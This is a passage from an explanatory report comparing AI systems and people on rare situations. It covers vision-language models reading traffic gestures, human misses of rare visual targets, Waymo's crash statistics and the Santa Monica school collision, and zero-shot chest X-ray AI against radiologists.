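Interpreting a police officer's wave is a more direct test of the hypothesis, since gestures have widely understood meanings that people often describe in writing. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) filmed one actor making eight traffic gestures, such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". They then asked three open models, with no special training for the task, to classify the gestures. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly reported gestures, where 1 is perfect. Licensed drivers scored only 0.70, so some of the gestures must have been ambiguous.

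These numbers are rough because the test used so few clips and older models. In an informal trial, Bossen and colleagues also showed GPT-4o a picture of a girl walking in front of a car with her arms at her sides. The model described her as raising an arm to wave or point. A car that acted on this description could conclude that she was signaling it to go. *Gesture Matters* (2026) points to a shortage of real recordings of pedestrians' gestures, which makes such models hard to train and test.

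*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tests recognising a gesture separately from choosing a response. It combines 600 photographs of six gestures with written descriptions of eight settings, such as a busy road, a crane lifting a load and the area around a moving robot arm. A raised palm might be a greeting in a living room but an emergency stop signal near the crane. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. No model scored above 56.2% even when told what the gesture was. A rule that ignored the picture and always gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%.

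GPT-4o also missed danger much more often than it saw danger where there was none. For example, the researchers counted a hand with the thumb and little finger extended, like a telephone, as a request for help if the person was alone in a hospital ward or care home. GPT-4o usually recognised the gesture, but in about half of these cases it concluded that no response was needed.

The correct answers are disputable, however, because they were agreed on by a small group that included the researchers. They also cover only 48 combinations of gesture and setting. The descriptions leave out who is gesturing, so a model can't tell a police officer from a passer-by, a difference that would often determine the correct answer on a real road. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

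Four of the five models almost never chose to check with a person, even though that was the correct answer for a quarter of the items. Photographs also can't test whether a model treats an instruction as still in force after the gesture ends, which was the problem behind Waymo's hand-signal recall.

### What the models see and hear

A model can use what it has learned about road rage only if its input contains evidence of it, and the driving models in this section receive very little such evidence.

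| Model | Cameras used | How far back the images go |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | Two, facing forward | Two seconds |
| SteerVLA | One, facing forward | Current image only |
| The nuReasoning model | Eight, all around | One second |

Neither Alpamayo-R1 nor SteerVLA, as tested, could detect a car approaching from behind. The nuReasoning model could, but two images taken a second apart can't show that the car has changed lanes four times. None of the three takes sound as input, so a ten-second horn blast would not affect them. No part of these systems would give their language backbones a written description of this driver.

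The choice of training examples adds to the problem. Motional's selection program used only front-camera footage and kept a clip only if something unusual had made the car change what it was doing. If a car didn't respond to an angry tailgater, the clip would probably not be in the dataset, though it might be a good example of a missed warning.

*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) argues for adding microphones, because horns, whistles and sirens carry instructions whose meaning depends on the rest of the scene. Based on the same recordings that Bossen and colleagues used, it concludes that interpreting traffic gestures from images alone is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions.

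Rear cameras, microphones and a longer memory would give a model more to process, which could slow its responses. Developers could limit the delay by keeping a short written record of each nearby driver's behaviour and updating it continually. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that language models reason much better when a program keeps such a record for them. To find out whether it helps a model deal with an angry driver, researchers would need a closed-loop test, in which the driver behind can calm down or retaliate depending on what the car does.

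## Are people really better than machines at rare situations?

The angry driver is an easy case for people, because a long horn blast gets anyone's attention and most drivers know what it means. Many other rare events come with no such signal, and people are bad at noticing things they seldom see, so a fair comparison with machines has to count those failures too.

### Missing what seldom appears

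In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target, such as a tool, among other objects in pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and have since found it in searches for letters, weapons in baggage, cancers in mammograms and hazards on the road. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

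*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. The analysis separated how well people can tell a target from everything else from how much evidence they want before reporting one. Suppose an observer's impression of a picture is a number that averages 0 without a target and 3 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An observer who reports a target whenever the number is above a threshold of 1.5 will miss 7% of targets and raise a false alarm on 7% of the other pictures. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 0.6%. The miss rate rises about as much as it did in Wolfe's experiment, even though the targets are no harder to see.

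The higher threshold can be sensible. In 10,000 pictures with 100 targets, it cuts the total number of mistakes from about 670 to about 90. But a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set an anomaly detector's threshold, though that threshold doesn't rise by itself when targets are scarce.

Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in the threshold, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, and no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets apart. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. The average may be too high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

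The evidence about driving is mixed. In a study by Song and Wolfe, people were more likely to miss road hazards when they were rare, but only if they got immediate feedback. It is hard to say which condition is closer to real driving, where someone who overlooks a hazard often comes to no harm and never finds out.

People miss extremely rare targets still more often, even when they know in advance what to look for. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage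 points.

Inattention is part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and slowing them down. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Engineers do something similar when they show a model clips of rare events more often than those events occur on the road.

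These experiments test whether people notice something, not whether they understand it. A driver who sees a patrol car weaving across the freeway may well work out what the officer wants, but a daydreaming driver may not see the car in time. Waymo's cars have often had the opposite problem, detecting a school bus or a flood and then responding badly.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Crash records include both kinds of failure. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the company's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

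To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and human mileage includes all of them. They raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

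Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to injure, which could lower its injury rate. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Newer cars don't explain the gap either. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

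The benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Waymo says a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but difficult, because mileage records don't show who was impaired. The figures also don't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. So the figures show that Waymo's cars crash less than the current mix of drivers, but not how much less they would crash than sober, attentive ones.

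### What outside researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

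The second figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method. They still depended on Waymo for the mileage and on companies for the crash reports, so their study is a better check on Waymo's calculations than on its data. The institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but says the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also warn that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

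The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If people there seldom report minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are. The article's headline calls the human standard "way too low", which is a fair objection to treating it as a target.

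The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the institute's study, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads in about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, and at that rate 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

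### How a good average can coexist with repeated failure

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenges that people face, because their crash rates are so low. This is a good argument about hazards that a large fleet meets regularly, such as another driver running a red light. The company's breakdown of injury crashes shows where its cars do better than human drivers.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
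|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the total difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Rear-end crashes are now the largest group for Waymo, mostly because other crashes have become so scarce. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. The high share of rear-end crashes in earlier Californian records therefore doesn't show that driverless cars are unusually likely to be hit from behind.

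A rare fault barely changes an average like this. Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 miles, Waymo's cars mishandle it every time, and one mistake in a hundred injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the cars would make about 2,700 mistakes and cause 27 injury crashes. Without the fault, their advantage over human drivers would be 85% instead of 82%.

Rivers's article mentions both Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and its two recalls of the entire fleet. Both can be accurate, because mistakes that injure nobody don't affect the crash figure. Waymo knew of no collisions from the faults behind its school-bus and freeway recalls, and its crash comparison excludes freeways.

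The average also doesn't show why the cars crash less. IIHS's 2020 *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of human crashes. To avoid the rest, the cars would also have to be programmed to put safety ahead of other aims. Waymo's reduction is much larger than a third. This suggests that its cars gain a lot from driving cautiously and keeping to the speed limit, which they can do without understanding unusual situations.

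### The child in Santa Monica

A single crash is even harder to compare. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

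Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

These speeds allow a rough check. A car braking hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 3.6 metres to go from 17 to 6 mph but only 1.3 metres to go from 17 to 14. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo is in effect claiming that an attentive person would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than its car did. This hardly underrates people, since American road engineers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react. Anyone who braked half a second later than the car would have hit the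 girl at 17 mph.

But the model puts the human driver in the same place at the same speed. Phil Koopman argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier in the chaos of the school run, or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The same rough calculation supports him. A driver doing 10 mph who braked 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would have stopped in about 2.8 metres, without reaching the girl.

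The *ODI Resume* (2026) from NHTSA, the regulator, mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and says the agency will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she stepped out.

The car probably reacted faster than a person would have, but a careful person might not have needed to react quickly. Nobody has shown how many human drivers would have been that careful. The speeds of other cars on that street on other school mornings would be a better guide to that than a model of a perfectly attentive driver or an imagined ideal driver.

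### Rare diseases

Radiologists have argued that they will remain necessary because they know the long tail of uncommon diseases. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail*, which compared radiologists and AI on the same cases. The study included 227 radiologists, chest X-rays from 324 patients and 79 possible findings. Each radiologist read about 46 cases and used a slider to estimate the probability of each finding.

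One of the two algorithms, CheXpert, had learned 12 of the findings from labelled X-rays. The other, CheXzero, is *zero-shot*, meaning that it can look for a disease without labelled examples of it. It learned by matching 377,110 X-rays with their reports. To test for a disease, it compares how well an X-ray matches two phrases, one for the disease being present and one for it being absent.

The researchers measured *concordance*. They took pairs of patients and checked how often a reader gave the higher probability to the patient whom a panel of chest specialists considered more likely to have the disease. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

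| Reader | Findings covered | Average concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 |

If CheXpert had to guess on the other 67 findings, its average would fall below 0.54, so an ordinary system trained on labels loses to people across the whole tail. But CheXzero beat the radiologists on common, less common and rare findings. The radiologists did only slightly better than guessing on the rare ones.

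This challenges the premise, but the challenge is weakest for the rarest diseases. The rare group consists of findings with an average probability below 0.2%, or less than one expected case each among the 324 patients. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel didn't think any patient was more likely than not to have the disease. The test therefore often measured how readers ranked patients who almost certainly didn't have it. A radiologist who sensibly put them all at 0% would gain little from such a ranking.

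Agarwal and colleagues also caution that turning a ranking into a diagnosis requires somebody to choose the probability at which to act, which is especially hard for uncommon diseases. CheXzero's scores varied more across findings, from 0.45 to 0.94, compared with 0.52 to 0.72 for the radiologists. Even so, CheXzero shows that a system can learn about rare cases from text without anyone labelling examples, much as developers hope driving models will.

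### Where each does better

Machines have the clearest advantage over people when the hazard is familiar and the difficulty is to keep watching for it. One example is a child running out from behind a parked car, which is rare for any one driver. A self-driving car can monitor every direction at once without lapses, and it can brake sooner than a person. Waymo's cars rarely run into the back of other vehicles and injure few pedestrians, which is good evidence of this advantage.

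People seem to do better than machines when they notice an event but its meaning is new to them, as with a traffic break or a dog straining at a leash they can't see. They also seem better at taking into account what others want when deciding what to do, although they misjudge strangers in predictable ways. The evidence for these advantages is weaker than the crash figures. Much of it compares recorded machine failures with what a sensible person would have done, but real drivers aren't always sensible, and some also passed the Austin school bus.

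No fair comparison between people and driverless cars exists for many of the disputed situations, including roadworks, police hand signals and angry drivers. A fair comparison would need counts of successes and failures for both. School buses would be a practical place to start, because Waymo's logs should show how many stopped buses its cars have encountered, and stop-arm cameras on some buses already film the human drivers who go past.
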